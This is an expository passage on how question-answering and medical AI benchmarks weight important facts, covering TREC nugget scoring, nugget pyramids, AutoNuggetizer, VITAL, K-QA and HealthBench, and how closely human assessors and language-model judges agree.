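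Lin and Demner-Fushman counted the questions with a median score of zero, meaning that at least half of the submitted answers scored zero. They found 22 out of 50 in 2003, 41 out of 64 in 2004 and 44 out of 75 in 2005. On these questions, the score could not distinguish a poor answer from a terrible one. Luck often determined whether a system returned the one passage with the vital nugget, and developers could not reliably predict which facts an assessor would call vital.

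The format probably contributed. From 2004, systems had to answer several specific questions about a subject and then give other interesting facts, with no credit for anything the earlier questions had covered. This removed some of the most obviously important facts, so assessors had to choose among the rest.

In 2005, someone at the University of Maryland wrote down the nuggets he thought were good for each question, and NIST scored his lists along with the systems' answers. Voorhees and Dang, in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, report that he did not do much better than the best system, with an average F-score of 0.299 compared with 0.248. His average recall was 0.296, so he typically named under a third of the nuggets the assessor considered vital. Voorhees and Dang suggest that people may differ this much about what is interesting, but they caution that he sometimes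 included facts that earlier questions had already covered. His answers were also shorter than the best systems', which lowered his score because the formula favors recall. His score suggests that one person's list is a poor guide to another's, though systems could still score higher than he did.

Assessors were also inconsistent in matching answers to the list. In 2004, 13 pairs of submissions contained identical answers to these questions. NIST had one assessor judge all the submissions for each question, but nine of the 13 pairs got different scores on at least one question, and one pair differed on 12 of 64. The errors mostly canceled out, and no pair's average scores differed by more than 0.012.

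### Replacing one label with several votes

Lin and Demner-Fushman proposed that several assessors vote on each nugget. They recruited nine people, a mix of graduate students and volunteers from the question-answering field, and gave them the questions and NIST's lists of nuggets for all three years. Each person labeled every nugget as vital or okay. Counting the original assessor's label, each nugget had ten votes.

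A nugget's weight is its number of "vital" votes divided by the highest number that any nugget on the same list received. Recall is calculated with these weights, and the length allowance stays the same. Lin and Demner-Fushman called the result a *nugget pyramid*, after the Pyramid method. It takes much less work than that method because nobody has to write new answers or compare lists, and the voters made snap judgments without reading any source documents. However, voters can't add nuggets, so the list will still lack any important fact that the first assessor overlooked.

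For AARP, a US organization for older people, the votes supported the original labels. NIST's assessor had marked four nuggets vital, including that AARP is the largest seniors' organization and that members must be at least 50. Those four got weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while none of the five okay nuggets got more than 0.2. An answer containing only the okay nuggets would have a recall of 0.5/3.9, or 0.13, instead of zero.

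The list, which comes from one assessor's notes, also has two entries for the millions AARP receives, one "for product endorsements" and one "from product endorsements." NIST's assessors wrote these notes for themselves, and Lin and Demner-Fushman acknowledge that some entries were hard for others to interpret. Some of the disagreement between voters may therefore be about what a nugget means.

Lin and Demner-Fushman rescored all the submissions with each assessor's labels in turn to see how much the choice of assessor affected the contest. They also rescored the submissions with the ten-vote weights. The table gives the results for each year.

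| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tau, official ranking and each new assessor's | 0.896 | 0.920 | 0.884 |
| Average tau, ten-vote ranking and each assessor's | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.927 |
| Questions with a median of zero, official labels | 22 of 50 | 41 of 64 | 44 of 75 |
| Questions with a median of zero, votes combined | 17 of 50 | 23 of 64 | 27 of 75 |

A tau of 0.9 means two rankings put about 95 of every 100 pairs of systems in the same order, so the official rankings were already fairly robust. Voting brought the rankings closer to each person's own ranking by one or two pairs in every 100. Part of that gain is expected, because each person's own votes count toward the weights, and an average tends to be closer to its members than they are to each other. Adding a second assessor provided most of the improvement, and adding more assessors made no statistically significant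 difference.

The number of zero medians kept falling until about five people had voted, so Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend using about five voters. Part of this drop also follows directly from the new rule, because a single "vital" vote gives a nugget some weight and answers containing it no longer score zero. Having fewer zeros makes it possible to rank more answers, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right.

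### The 2006 trial

NIST tried nugget pyramids alongside the official score in the 2006 contest, which had 75 questions and 59 submissions. *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) compares the two scoring methods. Eight people supplied nine sets of labels, because the assessor who wrote each list later labeled it again. The labels for the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward were as follows.

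| Fact | Assessor's first label | Same assessor, later | "Vital" labels out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wedding was in St. George's Chapel, Windsor | vital | vital | 6 |
| The Queen made the couple Earl and Countess of Wessex | okay | okay | 4 |
| The couple had a long courtship | vital | okay | 3 |
| The Queen was delighted with the match | okay | okay | 3 |
| All the marriages of Edward's siblings ended in divorce | okay | okay | 2 |
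| Edward had Prince William appear more cheerful in a photo | okay | okay | 0 |

The assessor changed their mind about the courtship. Across every pair of the nine sets of labels, the labels agree 59% of the time. A third of all the labels are "vital," so we would expect 56% agreement by chance, and kappa is only 0.08. Dang and Lin chose this example to illustrate disagreement, and earlier questions had already asked whom Edward married and when they got engaged, so this example can't show how much assessors typically agree. The AARP list shows that they sometimes agree well.

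Disagreement like this can completely change a single answer's score. An answer that mentions only the Queen's delight and the couple's new titles contains neither of the two facts the original assessor labeled vital, so its recall is 0. Another assessor marked only the Queen's delight as vital, which gives the same answer a recall of 1.

The disagreement mostly disappears when scores are averaged over all 75 questions. Dang and Lin found a Pearson correlation of 0.987 between the submissions' average scores under the official labels and under the pooled votes. For individual questions, the correlation was 0.870. In 16.4% of cases, an answer that scored zero under the official labels got some credit under the pooled votes.

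The votes also made it easier to tell systems apart. Of the 1,711 pairs of submissions, 557 had a statistically significant difference under the official score and 617 under the pyramid score. This is better evidence for voting than the drop in zero medians, since it shows that the added detail in the scores was not just noise. Each assessor spent only a couple of hours on the labeling. NIST planned to make the pyramid score official in 2007.

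Dang and Lin acknowledge that their pooled weights describe a "mythical average user," whereas the original assessor's labels at least reflect what one real person wanted. As an alternative, they scored each answer separately against each person's labels and averaged the scores. Pooling the votes assumes that some facts are inherently more interesting than others, while averaging the scores assumes only that particular people want particular facts.

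In practice the two methods gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.985 even on individual questions. Both give the invented answer about Prince Edward's wedding an average recall of 0.39, but none of the nine sets of labels gives it that score. Three give it 0, one gives it 1, and the other five range from 0.33 to 0.67. Neither method preserves these differences between readers.

A share of votes, like a weight in the Pyramid method, doesn't show how badly anyone needs a fact. Dang and Lin considered asking each assessor to rate every nugget on a finer scale, which would have helped, but decided it would cost too much.

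### Why rankings survive disagreement

People can disagree this much about single facts without changing the order of the systems for two reasons. First, a strict assessor lowers every system's score, as happened in Voorhees's trial. Second, the remaining differences between assessors tend to cancel out over many questions. If changing the assessor moves a system's score on each question up or down by about 0.2 at random, the average over 75 questions moves by only about 0.2/√75, or 0.02.

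Systems with similar scores can still swap ranks. Voorhees notes in a 2004 report that, with the 50 questions of 2003, two systems' scores had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real, and few submissions differed by that much. In 2005, with 75 questions, the best submissions from the top ten groups were all within 0.057 of each other. A high tau over a whole contest comes largely from the easy comparisons between good and bad systems.

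The same pattern appears when people judge whole documents instead of facts. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes relabeling a 2019 TREC document-search test with two additional annotators for every topic. Agreement was low, but the ranking of systems remained stable. The researchers also scored the annotators as if they were competing systems, and found that the test could no longer meaningfully distinguish between systems at the level of the best ones. Differences between human judges matter more as systems improve, because the gaps between systems become smaller than the gaps between people.

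Averaging removes only disagreement that varies at random from question to question. If one group of readers consistently wants facts about costs and another wants safety warnings, a system that favors costs will do well with the first group on every question, and adding questions won't change that. The TREC studies could not detect such an effect because all the assessors represented the same average newspaper reader. The stable rankings in these studies therefore don't show that, for example, Pichert and Anderson's homebuyers and burglars would rank systems alike.

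The TREC results also offer only limited reassurance about comparing a model's ranking of facts with a person's, because that comparison depends on the individual labels. Averaging over questions can still show whether one model agrees with people more often than another, but it can't show whether the model or the assessor is wrong about a particular fact, such as the Queen's delight.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) applies the method to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. In this version, a language model does much of the assessors' work.

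## Importance labels assigned by language models in AutoNuggetizer and VITAL

Until recently, only people decided which nuggets were vital. In 2024, TREC's organizers tried having a language model do this and the rest of the assessor's work. Ronak Pradeep and colleagues describe the program, AutoNuggetizer, in *The Great Nugget Recall*. Its judge model, the language model that stands in for a person, was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

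The organizers of TREC's 2024 contest in retrieval-augmented generation built AutoNuggetizer for the event. The 301 questions came from the logs of Microsoft's Bing search engine and called for long answers that covered several sides of a topic, such as "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade." Systems drew on 113 million passages and could write answers of up to 400 words.

### How AutoNuggetizer works

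A separate model-based program first selects the passages related to the question. GPT-4o then goes through them, updating a single list of nuggets. The prompt calls for at most 30 nuggets, each no longer than 12 words, in decreasing order of importance.

GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay in response to a second prompt, which uses almost the same definitions as in 2003. The prompt includes the question and up to ten nuggets at a time, but not the passages. NIST's assessors had an average newspaper reader in mind, but this prompt doesn't specify who is asking or why. The program then keeps the 20 most important nuggets, so the ones it drops are mostly those labeled okay.

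Finally, GPT-4o reads a system's answer and decides whether it supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is recall over the vital nuggets:

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully supports}}{\text{vital nuggets on the list}}$$

This score gives no credit for partial support or for okay nuggets, though in 2003 an okay nugget did increase the length an answer was allowed. A second score, which Pradeep and colleagues call "All Strict," is the share of all nuggets that the answer fully supports, regardless of their labels.

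The table shows how one answer about the triangle trade fared on five sample nuggets from each of two lists. GPT-4o made the first list and checked the answer against it. A NIST assessor made the second list by editing a model's draft, then checked the answer against it by hand.

| List | What African rulers did | Label | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | yes |
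| GPT-4o | Waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | no |
| GPT-4o | Exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partly |
| GPT-4o | Were crucial for the trade's scale | vital | yes |
| GPT-4o | Increased slavery at home through the trade | okay | partly |
| NIST | Sold slaves to European traders | vital | yes |
| NIST | Sold war captives | okay | no |
| NIST | Sold criminals | okay | no |
| NIST | Sold debtors | okay | no |
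| NIST | Did lasting harm to Africa | okay | no |

On these samples alone, the answer's vital score would be 2/4 with GPT-4o's list and 1/1 with the assessor's, but its real scores depend on the full lists, which are longer. GPT-4o labeled the wars that supplied captives as vital, while the assessor labeled the sale of war captives as okay. These are slightly different facts, so even here GPT-4o and the assessor may not have disagreed about importance.

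### The comparison with NIST's assessors

NIST's assessors judged 45 submissions on 56 of the questions. For 36 questions, they started from 30 nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, with the importance labels removed, and could add, delete or combine nuggets. This took about an hour per question. For the other 20, they wrote the list from scratch, which took about two and a half hours. The assessor who made a list also matched the answers to it, without seeing any model's decisions.

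Pradeep and colleagues then ranked the submissions by the assessors' scores and by the fully automatic ones.

| | Lists edited by assessors (36 questions) | Lists written by assessors (20 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tau between rankings, vital nuggets only | 0.887 | 0.727 |
| Tau between rankings, all nuggets equal | 0.901 | 0.758 |
| Nuggets per question, assessors | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Nuggets per question, GPT-4o | 18.2 | 18.7 |
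| Share labeled vital, assessors | 61.1% | 59.0% |
| Share labeled vital, GPT-4o | 66.2% | 70.3% |

A tau of 0.887 means that about 94 of every 100 pairs of submissions came out in the same order. Researchers in this field usually accept that level of agreement for a new measure. With the lists written from scratch, about 86 of every 100 pairs did. Some of that drop comes from having fewer questions, because tau also fell to 0.826 when Pradeep and colleagues recalculated the first comparison with only 20 questions. They suggest that the drafts may also have influenced the assessors who edited them, which would inflate the agreement in the first comparison.

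Agreement on single questions was much lower. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the submissions separately for each of the 36 questions, the average tau for the vital score was 0.490, which means that about 75 in every 100 pairs of submissions were in the same order in both rankings. They conclude that the method is inadequate for working out what is wrong with an individual answer.

Some of this disagreement comes from matching answers to nuggets, which has nothing to do with importance. When GPT-4o did only the matching, using the assessors' own edited lists and labels, the average tau per question was 0.662. Letting GPT-4o make the lists as well lowered tau by another 0.17, but that step changed the choice of passages, the facts on the list and the labels all at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the labels.

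The shares of vital nuggets don't settle this either. Pradeep and colleagues take them as a sign that people are more conservative about calling a nugget vital. They may be right, but the assessors and GPT-4o labeled different lists. GPT-4o's lists had four or five more nuggets per question, and the program had already sorted the nuggets by importance and trimmed the longer lists, which raises the vital share. In the first comparison, GPT-4o's lists had about 12 vital and 6 okay nuggets per question, and the assessors' had about 9 and 5. An assessor who calls 9 of 14 nuggets vital might well call 12 of 18 vital if given the longer list.

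A direct test would have GPT-4o and the assessors label the same list of nuggets. The assessors have already labeled roughly 780 nuggets for the 56 questions, so the test would only require running AutoNuggetizer's labeling prompt on those nuggets and calculating kappa. Even perfect agreement would only show that GPT-4o matches one assessor on each list, and the earlier TREC tests showed how much assessors can differ from each other.

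### Why rankings can agree when labels do not

Suppose a list has ten nuggets. An assessor calls the first five vital, and a model calls the other five vital. They disagree about every nugget, so kappa is −1. Suppose also that system X covers four nuggets from each half, system Y covers three and system Z covers two. The assessor's labels give the three systems scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and so do the model's. The rankings agree perfectly because a system that covers more nuggets from one half also covers more from the other.

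Real systems are messier, but the TREC results suggest something similar. The rankings agreed slightly better when the scores ignored the labels (0.901 compared with 0.887), so the labels can't have produced the agreement.

Random labels would probably have done nearly as well, because GPT-4o labeled two-thirds of the nuggets vital, and a score based on that many of them will usually be close to the unweighted score. Suppose an answer supports 40% of the 18 nuggets on a list, and 12 of the 18 are labeled vital at random. The answer's vital score will typically be within about 0.08 of 0.40. Averaging over 36 questions reduces the error to about 0.014, which is too small to change most of the ranking.

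The same gap appears in document search when a model does the labeling. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) cites tests of the program that picks passages for AutoNuggetizer. The program's labels had a kappa of 0.3 to 0.5 with human labels, while the rankings had a tau of 0.87 to 0.94.

Arabzadeh and Clarke also tried using AutoNuggetizer itself, again with GPT-4o, to judge passages. A passage scored higher the more nuggets it supported. They ranked the search systems from three years of a TREC contest by these scores and compared the rankings with the official ones, which were based on human labels.

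| Tau with the official ranking | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuggets equal | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.769 |
| Okay nuggets count half | 0.860 | 0.829 | 0.760 |
| Vital nuggets only | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.712 |

Ignoring GPT-4o's importance labels gave the best agreement in all three years, whether or not partial support received credit. This doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because leaving out the okay nuggets also leaves less information about each passage, and a passage's relevance to a query differs from a fact's importance in an answer. But if the labels captured something that people care about, we might expect using them to improve agreement at least once.

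A high tau between system rankings is weak evidence that a model and a person agree about importance. TREC needed an automatic score that could replace the human one for comparing systems, and a high tau shows that it can, at least until developers start tuning their systems to the judge model.

### Changes in TREC 2025

The next year's contest replaced short questions with 105 "narratives" of two or three sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone interested in the effects of sports on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and the business side. A narrative contains more detail about what the reader wants than a search query does. But models wrote the narratives from groups of related queries, so none of them came from an actual reader.

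Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, now proposed nuggets separately, and GPT-4.1 merged their lists. The organizers also added a score that depends less on the importance labels. They split each narrative into parts, such as "athlete compensation issues," and counted a part as covered if the answer fully supported at least one nugget from that part.

NIST's assessors edited the nuggets for 22 narratives and could change their importance labels. Records of how often they did so would be useful evidence about the models' labels, although an assessor who sees a label first may tend to keep it. Upadhyay and colleagues compare scores instead. On individual narratives, the automatic vital scores were furthest from the assessors' when models did everything, closer when people chose the relevant documents, and closest when people had also edited the nuggets and their labels.

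These differences barely affected the overall ranking. NIST's assessors matched answers to nuggets by hand for 20 submissions. In the published averages, all three versions of the automatic score ordered roughly nine in ten pairs of those submissions the same way as the manual score. Someone looking only at the rankings could easily conclude that it matters little who decides which nuggets are vital.

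The scores are less stable than the ranking of submissions. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors when matching answers to the same edited lists, finding full support for 27% of nuggets where they found it for 36%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the assessors and gave all 20 submissions higher vital scores. The submission that the assessors scored highest got 0.39 from them and 0.48 from GPT-4.1. A vital score of 0.45 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model did the matching.

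### Checking the labels directly

Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared a model's importance labels with people's in *DeepScholar-Bench*, a test that asks a system to write the "related work" section of a research paper, given the abstract. They used AutoNuggetizer's method to extract nuggets from the paper's own related work section, and a model labeled the nuggets vital or okay. Eleven doctoral students in computer science judged whether each nugget was vital for understanding the paper, okay or irrelevant.

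The students' majority vote matched the model's label for 83% of the nuggets. The students and the model each labeled two-thirds of the nuggets vital, so they would agree on 56% by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.63, which would be respectable even for agreement between two people.

However, the students may have judged as few as 12 nuggets, because the published percentages (58.33, 25.00, 8.33 and 8.33) match 7, 3, 1 and 1 out of 12. A larger multiple of 12 is also possible. If there were only 12, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%, and the lower end is no better than chance. An appendix to the same paper reports 72% agreement on nugget importance. If the share of vital labels was the same there, kappa would be only 0.37.

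Patel and colleagues ran a larger check of whether a model agrees with people about which references are essential to a related-work section and which could be left out. Annotators each chose a paper they knew well and picked at least six important references and six unimportant ones. Over more than 130 judgments, the model agreed with them 66% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.32. It missed nearly half of the references that people considered important. (The appendix gives a higher figure here, 82%.) Deciding which references a reader can't do without is similar to deciding which facts are important.

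These results suggest that a model's importance labels agree with people's more often than chance would predict, but are far from interchangeable with them. The results don't support a more precise conclusion. The labels also don't affect the benchmark's own coverage score, because Patel and colleagues count all nuggets equally when they compute it.

All these labels came from models that are now well behind the best available. A stronger model's labels might match people's more often, though the model still couldn't determine who is asking unless the prompt included that information.

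### Nugget scores and users' votes

Another way to check nugget scores is to see whether people prefer the higher-scoring answers to their own questions. On the site Search Arena, a user enters a question, gets answers from two unnamed systems that can search the web, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Unlike the TREC tests, Search Arena has real readers who want the answers for a real purpose.

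Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, applied AutoNuggetizer with GPT-4.1 to about 5,100 of these contests. For each question, the model listed about 12 nuggets drawn from web pages and the two answers. The researchers called a contest a tie if the two answers' scores differed by 0.07 or less.

The nugget scores favored the same answer as users in 54.7% of cases where users preferred the first answer and 52.5% where they preferred the second. Both figures count ties as disagreements, so they shouldn't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Across the 3,475 contests in which users picked a winner, the scores matched the user's choice in 1,862, favored the other answer in 817 and were tied in the rest. When the scores did favor one answer, it was therefore the user's choice about 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 did about as well (68%) when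 asked directly which answer was better, though its verdict was almost never a tie.

This is decent evidence that people prefer answers with more relevant facts, although answers with more nuggets are also likely to be longer, and users may simply like longer answers. It doesn't support the importance labels, because Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues didn't use them. They found the vital-only score too strict when there were few nuggets, and chose one that counts every nugget equally and gives credit for partial support. Rescoring the same contests with only the vital nuggets, and then with an equal number chosen at random, would show whether the labels help predict votes.

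A general list of nuggets can miss what a particular user wants. In one of the disagreements, a user had typed only the word "Potatoes." One answer covered the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other covered varieties and how to cook them. The nugget scores favored the first, but the user voted for the second. Scores and votes disagreed slightly more often for ambiguous questions (19%) than for those that called mainly for knowledge (15%).

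### VITAL and falsified key facts

AutoNuggetizer's labels determine which omissions count. Wanner and colleagues extended importance labels to errors. They started from FActScore, a widely used measure that splits an answer into small claims, weights them equally, and reports the share that a trusted source supports. For VITAL, they asked GPT-4o to rank an answer's claims by how much they matter to the question, whether or not they are true, and to label each one vital, okay or less important.

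VITAL precision is the share of an answer's vital claims that the source supports. VITAL recall is the share of AutoNuggetizer's vital nuggets that the answer covers. VITAL also gives each answer two yes-or-no flags, one for any unsupported vital claim and one for any missing vital nugget.

To test these measures, the researchers took 6,733 questions from six existing collections and had GPT-4o write a paragraph answering each. GPT-4o then made two copies of every answer, changing as little as possible, so that one left out the most important piece of information and the other got it wrong. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the original answer begins by calling him a leader of the Apache. The first copy drops that sentence, and the second changes "Apache" to "Sioux." The collection of altered answers is called VITALERRORS.

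The table gives the results for the 3,000 questions with a single correct answer, all in percent.

| | Normal answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| VITAL precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| VITAL recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Answers with any missing vital nugget | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

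Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and VITAL precision by 24. Most of this difference arises because a normal answer had about 22 claims, of which GPT-4o labeled about 4 vital, so a single error lowers VITAL precision more. The averages imply that falsifying the key fact added roughly 1.3 unsupported claims, about 1.2 of them vital, so GPT-4o labeled the altered fact vital in most cases.

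Neither precision score measures omissions, because precision covers only the claims that are present. Recall is the right measure for omissions, and leaving out the key fact cut VITAL recall nearly in half.

The flag for unsupported vital claims appeared on 90% of falsified answers, but also on 45% of normal ones. Some of those normal answers may contain real mistakes, because GPT-4o wrote them and nobody corrected them, and others may contain true statements that the source doesn't mention. A flag therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the main point is wrong. If one answer in ten had a falsified key fact, fewer than one in five flagged answers would have one.

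The results are weaker for the other 3,733 questions, which are open-ended and include requests for a short biography. Falsifying the most important fact lowered FActScore by 5 points and VITAL precision by only 7. GPT-4o called about 11 claims per answer vital, so each one had less effect on the score. The flag for missing nuggets was little help, because it was triggered by 87% of normal answers and 91% of those with the key fact removed. Wanner and colleagues say it isn't clear whether a person's job, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography.

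VITAL therefore works best where people disagree least about importance. Everyone can agree, for example, that an answer about Geronimo's tribe should name the tribe. The experiment is also partly circular. GPT-4o both chose the most important fact to spoil and labeled the claims afterward, so the result shows that its labels are consistent with its own choices. This hardly matters for single-answer questions, where people would usually choose the same fact, but for a biography a person might have chosen a different fact, and the labels might then have missed it.

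The main VITAL measures ignore claims that aren't vital. Wanner and colleagues also tried weights that fall steadily from the top-ranked claim to the bottom one, but they consider it a strong assumption that each claim matters more than the next. They leave open how to find better weights, which they say would require matching users' preferences, and these may vary with the type of question.

One solution is to have people judge importance and use the model only for matching. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes a system in which experts write the nuggets and sort them into those an answer must include, those it should include and those it should avoid. The last group is for wrong, off-topic or otherwise unwanted information, which the vital and okay labels provide no way to penalize. The model then checks each answer against the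 list and records its evidence.

The 2024 TREC results favor having assessors write the lists and GPT-4o work from them, since agreement on single questions was much better that way than when GPT-4o made its own lists. But writing a list took an assessor two and a half hours per question, and someone still has to decide whose judgment of importance the list should reflect.

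## Physicians' weights for medical answers in K-QA and HealthBench

In two public medical tests, physicians decide which facts count. They know which omissions could hurt someone and which statements are better left out, and counting writers or votes reveals neither. K-QA, from the online health company K Health, sorts facts into two groups much like TREC's vital and okay nuggets. OpenAI's HealthBench gives each criterion points, which can be negative.

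### Must-have statements in K-QA

For their test *K-QA*, Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) collected 1,212 questions that K Health's users had asked in text chats, such as how genital herpes differs from HPV. They kept only questions that a physician could answer without knowing the patient's history. Six of the company's physicians answered 201 of the questions for a lay reader, and another physician reviewed the answers. This took about 400 hours, or two hours per answer.

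GPT-4 drafted a split of the answers into statements, and six other physicians corrected about 7% of them. The physicians then labeled each of the resulting 1,589 statements "must have" if it is crucial to tell the patient, or "nice to have" if it is informative but not clinically crucial. For a question about itching from ringworm, they labeled three of the four statements "must have" and the fourth, which was about ringworm but not itching, "nice to have". In all, they labeled 892 statements (56%) "must have".

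The labeling took about 20 hours, or 45 seconds of a physician's time per statement. The six physicians settled the labels by discussion, so all of them considered each statement. There is no record of how often they disagreed at first.

To score an answer, a judge model (GPT-4 again) compares it with each statement on the list and decides whether the answer conveys the statement, contradicts it or does neither. Manes and colleagues calculate two scores from these decisions:

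$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{\text{must-have statements conveyed}}{\text{must-have statements on the list}}$$

$$\text{hallucinations} = \text{number of statements of either kind that the answer contradicts}$$

One patient asked about taking Buspar, an anxiety drug, with Zoloft, an antidepressant. The physicians' answer warns that the combination may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. A model answered that there were no known major interactions. This answer conveyed none of the must-haves and contradicted one statement, so it scored 0 for comprehensiveness and 1 for hallucinations.

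The must-haves all count equally, so the way physicians split an answer affects its score. The guidelines say to split a list into separate statements if each item matters on its own, as with the vaccines for a trip to Brazil. An example in the GPT-4 prompt, about a woman with pain in her lower right abdomen, yields ten possible causes and five reasons to seek medical attention. If physicians labeled all 15 must-have, the causes together would count twice as much as the reasons, and endometriosis would count as much as an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal.

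Manes and colleagues tested models that are long outdated. GPT-4 conveyed 57.5% of the must-haves when given only the question. With three worked examples and more detailed instructions, it conveyed 67.7%, the best result. The instructions were to include relevant information the patient hadn't asked for and to mention special cases such as pregnancy. Some of the earlier omissions therefore probably occurred because the question alone didn't specify what the physicians wanted. GPT-4's answers also grew from 63 words to 133, which left more room for must-haves. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Bard averaged 242 words and conveyed only 62.5%.

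These results don't show whether the models favored the must-haves, because Manes and colleagues don't report how many nice-to-have statements the answers conveyed. If GPT-4 also conveyed 57% of those, its choices would show no sign of the physicians' priorities. The judge model's decisions for each statement would be enough to check this.

### Points in HealthBench

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, or about ten per conversation. OpenAI built it in 2025 with 262 physicians who have practiced across 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations simulate exchanges between a model and either a member of the public or a clinician. Some are machine-generated, and others come from people trying to make models fail.

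Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists factual accuracy, sending people to the right level of care, and following instructions among the things the criteria cover. A HealthBench score therefore measures more than which facts an answer includes.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring procedure. A judge model decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The points for all the criteria it meets, positive and negative, are then added up and divided by the highest total possible. If *w*ⱼ is the number of points for criterion *j*, and *z*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, the score for one conversation is

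$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{w_j > 0} w_j}$$

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby's fever, and a physician has written these four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Met by the answer | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the baby needs to see a doctor urgently | +10 | yes | 10 |
| Asks how high the temperature is | +5 | no | 0 |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | +2 | yes | 2 |
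| Suggests giving the baby aspirin | −8 | yes | −8 |

The positive criteria add up to 17 points. The answer receives 10 + 2 − 8 = 4 points, so it scores 4/17, or 24%. If it hadn't suggested aspirin, it would score 71%. An answer that suggested aspirin and met no other criterion would score −47%, while an empty answer would score 0%.

The final score is the average over all conversations. Only this average is limited to between 0 and 100%, so a harmful answer can cancel out some of the credit for good answers elsewhere. Every conversation counts equally, however many points it has. Urgent referral makes up 59% of the possible points in this example but would make up only 20% in a conversation with 50 positive points. The points therefore show a criterion's importance only relative to the other criteria for the same conversation.

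### What negative points add

Frequency counts can't fall below zero, so a fact that no writer mentions gets the same weight whether the writers thought it trivial, misleading or dangerous. TREC's length penalty lowered the score for unwanted material, but only based on its length. With negative points, a physician can penalize three harmful words about aspirin more than a paragraph of harmless background.

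A true statement can deserve negative points too. An answer to the parent might open with a long, accurate list of rare and fatal causes of fever, which might frighten the parent and make the advice to see a doctor easy to miss. K-QA can't penalize this because its hallucination count covers only contradictions of the physicians' statements.

Manes and colleagues had to work around the lack of negative weights when they wrote K-QA's guidelines. ACE inhibitors and ARBs, two common types of drug for high blood pressure, are alternatives that a patient shouldn't take together. If each had its own must-have statement, an answer that recommended taking both would get full credit for bad advice. The guidelines therefore call for a single statement that the patient should take one or the other "but not both."

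Negative points cover only the mistakes that a physician thought of, so an answer that suggested some other unsafe drug might lose no points. Adding positive and negative points together also lets good advice make up for bad. In the example, telling the parent to see a doctor (+10) more than offsets suggesting aspirin (−8). A physician might well consider any answer that suggests aspirin unacceptable, and a rule that fails such an answer outright would express that better than a sum.

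### How far physicians and judge models agree

The published agreement figures for both tests cover whether an answer contains or does something, not how much that matters. For K-QA, three physicians compared 50 answers with 402 statements. Pairs of physicians agreed 83.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three 83.0% of the time, and Manes and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as a person. This comparison slightly overstates GPT-4's performance, because a majority is less erratic than a single physician and so easier to agree with.

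HealthBench has far more data. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. At least two physicians judged each of 29,511 cases, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them. Since 77% of the judgments were "met," two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.36. The judgments cover just 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations, so they don't show how well physicians agree on the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

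The judge model, GPT-4.1, did about as well as a physician. Its F1, averaged over the "met" and "not met" decisions, was 0.709. When Borgohain and Mariathas compared physicians with each other, this F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the type of conversation.

Physicians disagreed most often when the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context, in 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. This fits the evidence from Pichert and Anderson that people need to know who the reader is before they can agree on what matters, although here the physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion rather than how much it mattered. The effect is small, as missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

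None of this would reveal disagreement about the points. Two physicians could agree on which answers met the criterion for urgent referral even if one gave it +10 and the other would have given it +4. To check the points, a second physician would have to assign them without seeing the first physician's. As with TREC's labels, random differences would probably matter little for ranking models but a lot for comparing a model's priorities with a physician's.

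### Scores in 2026

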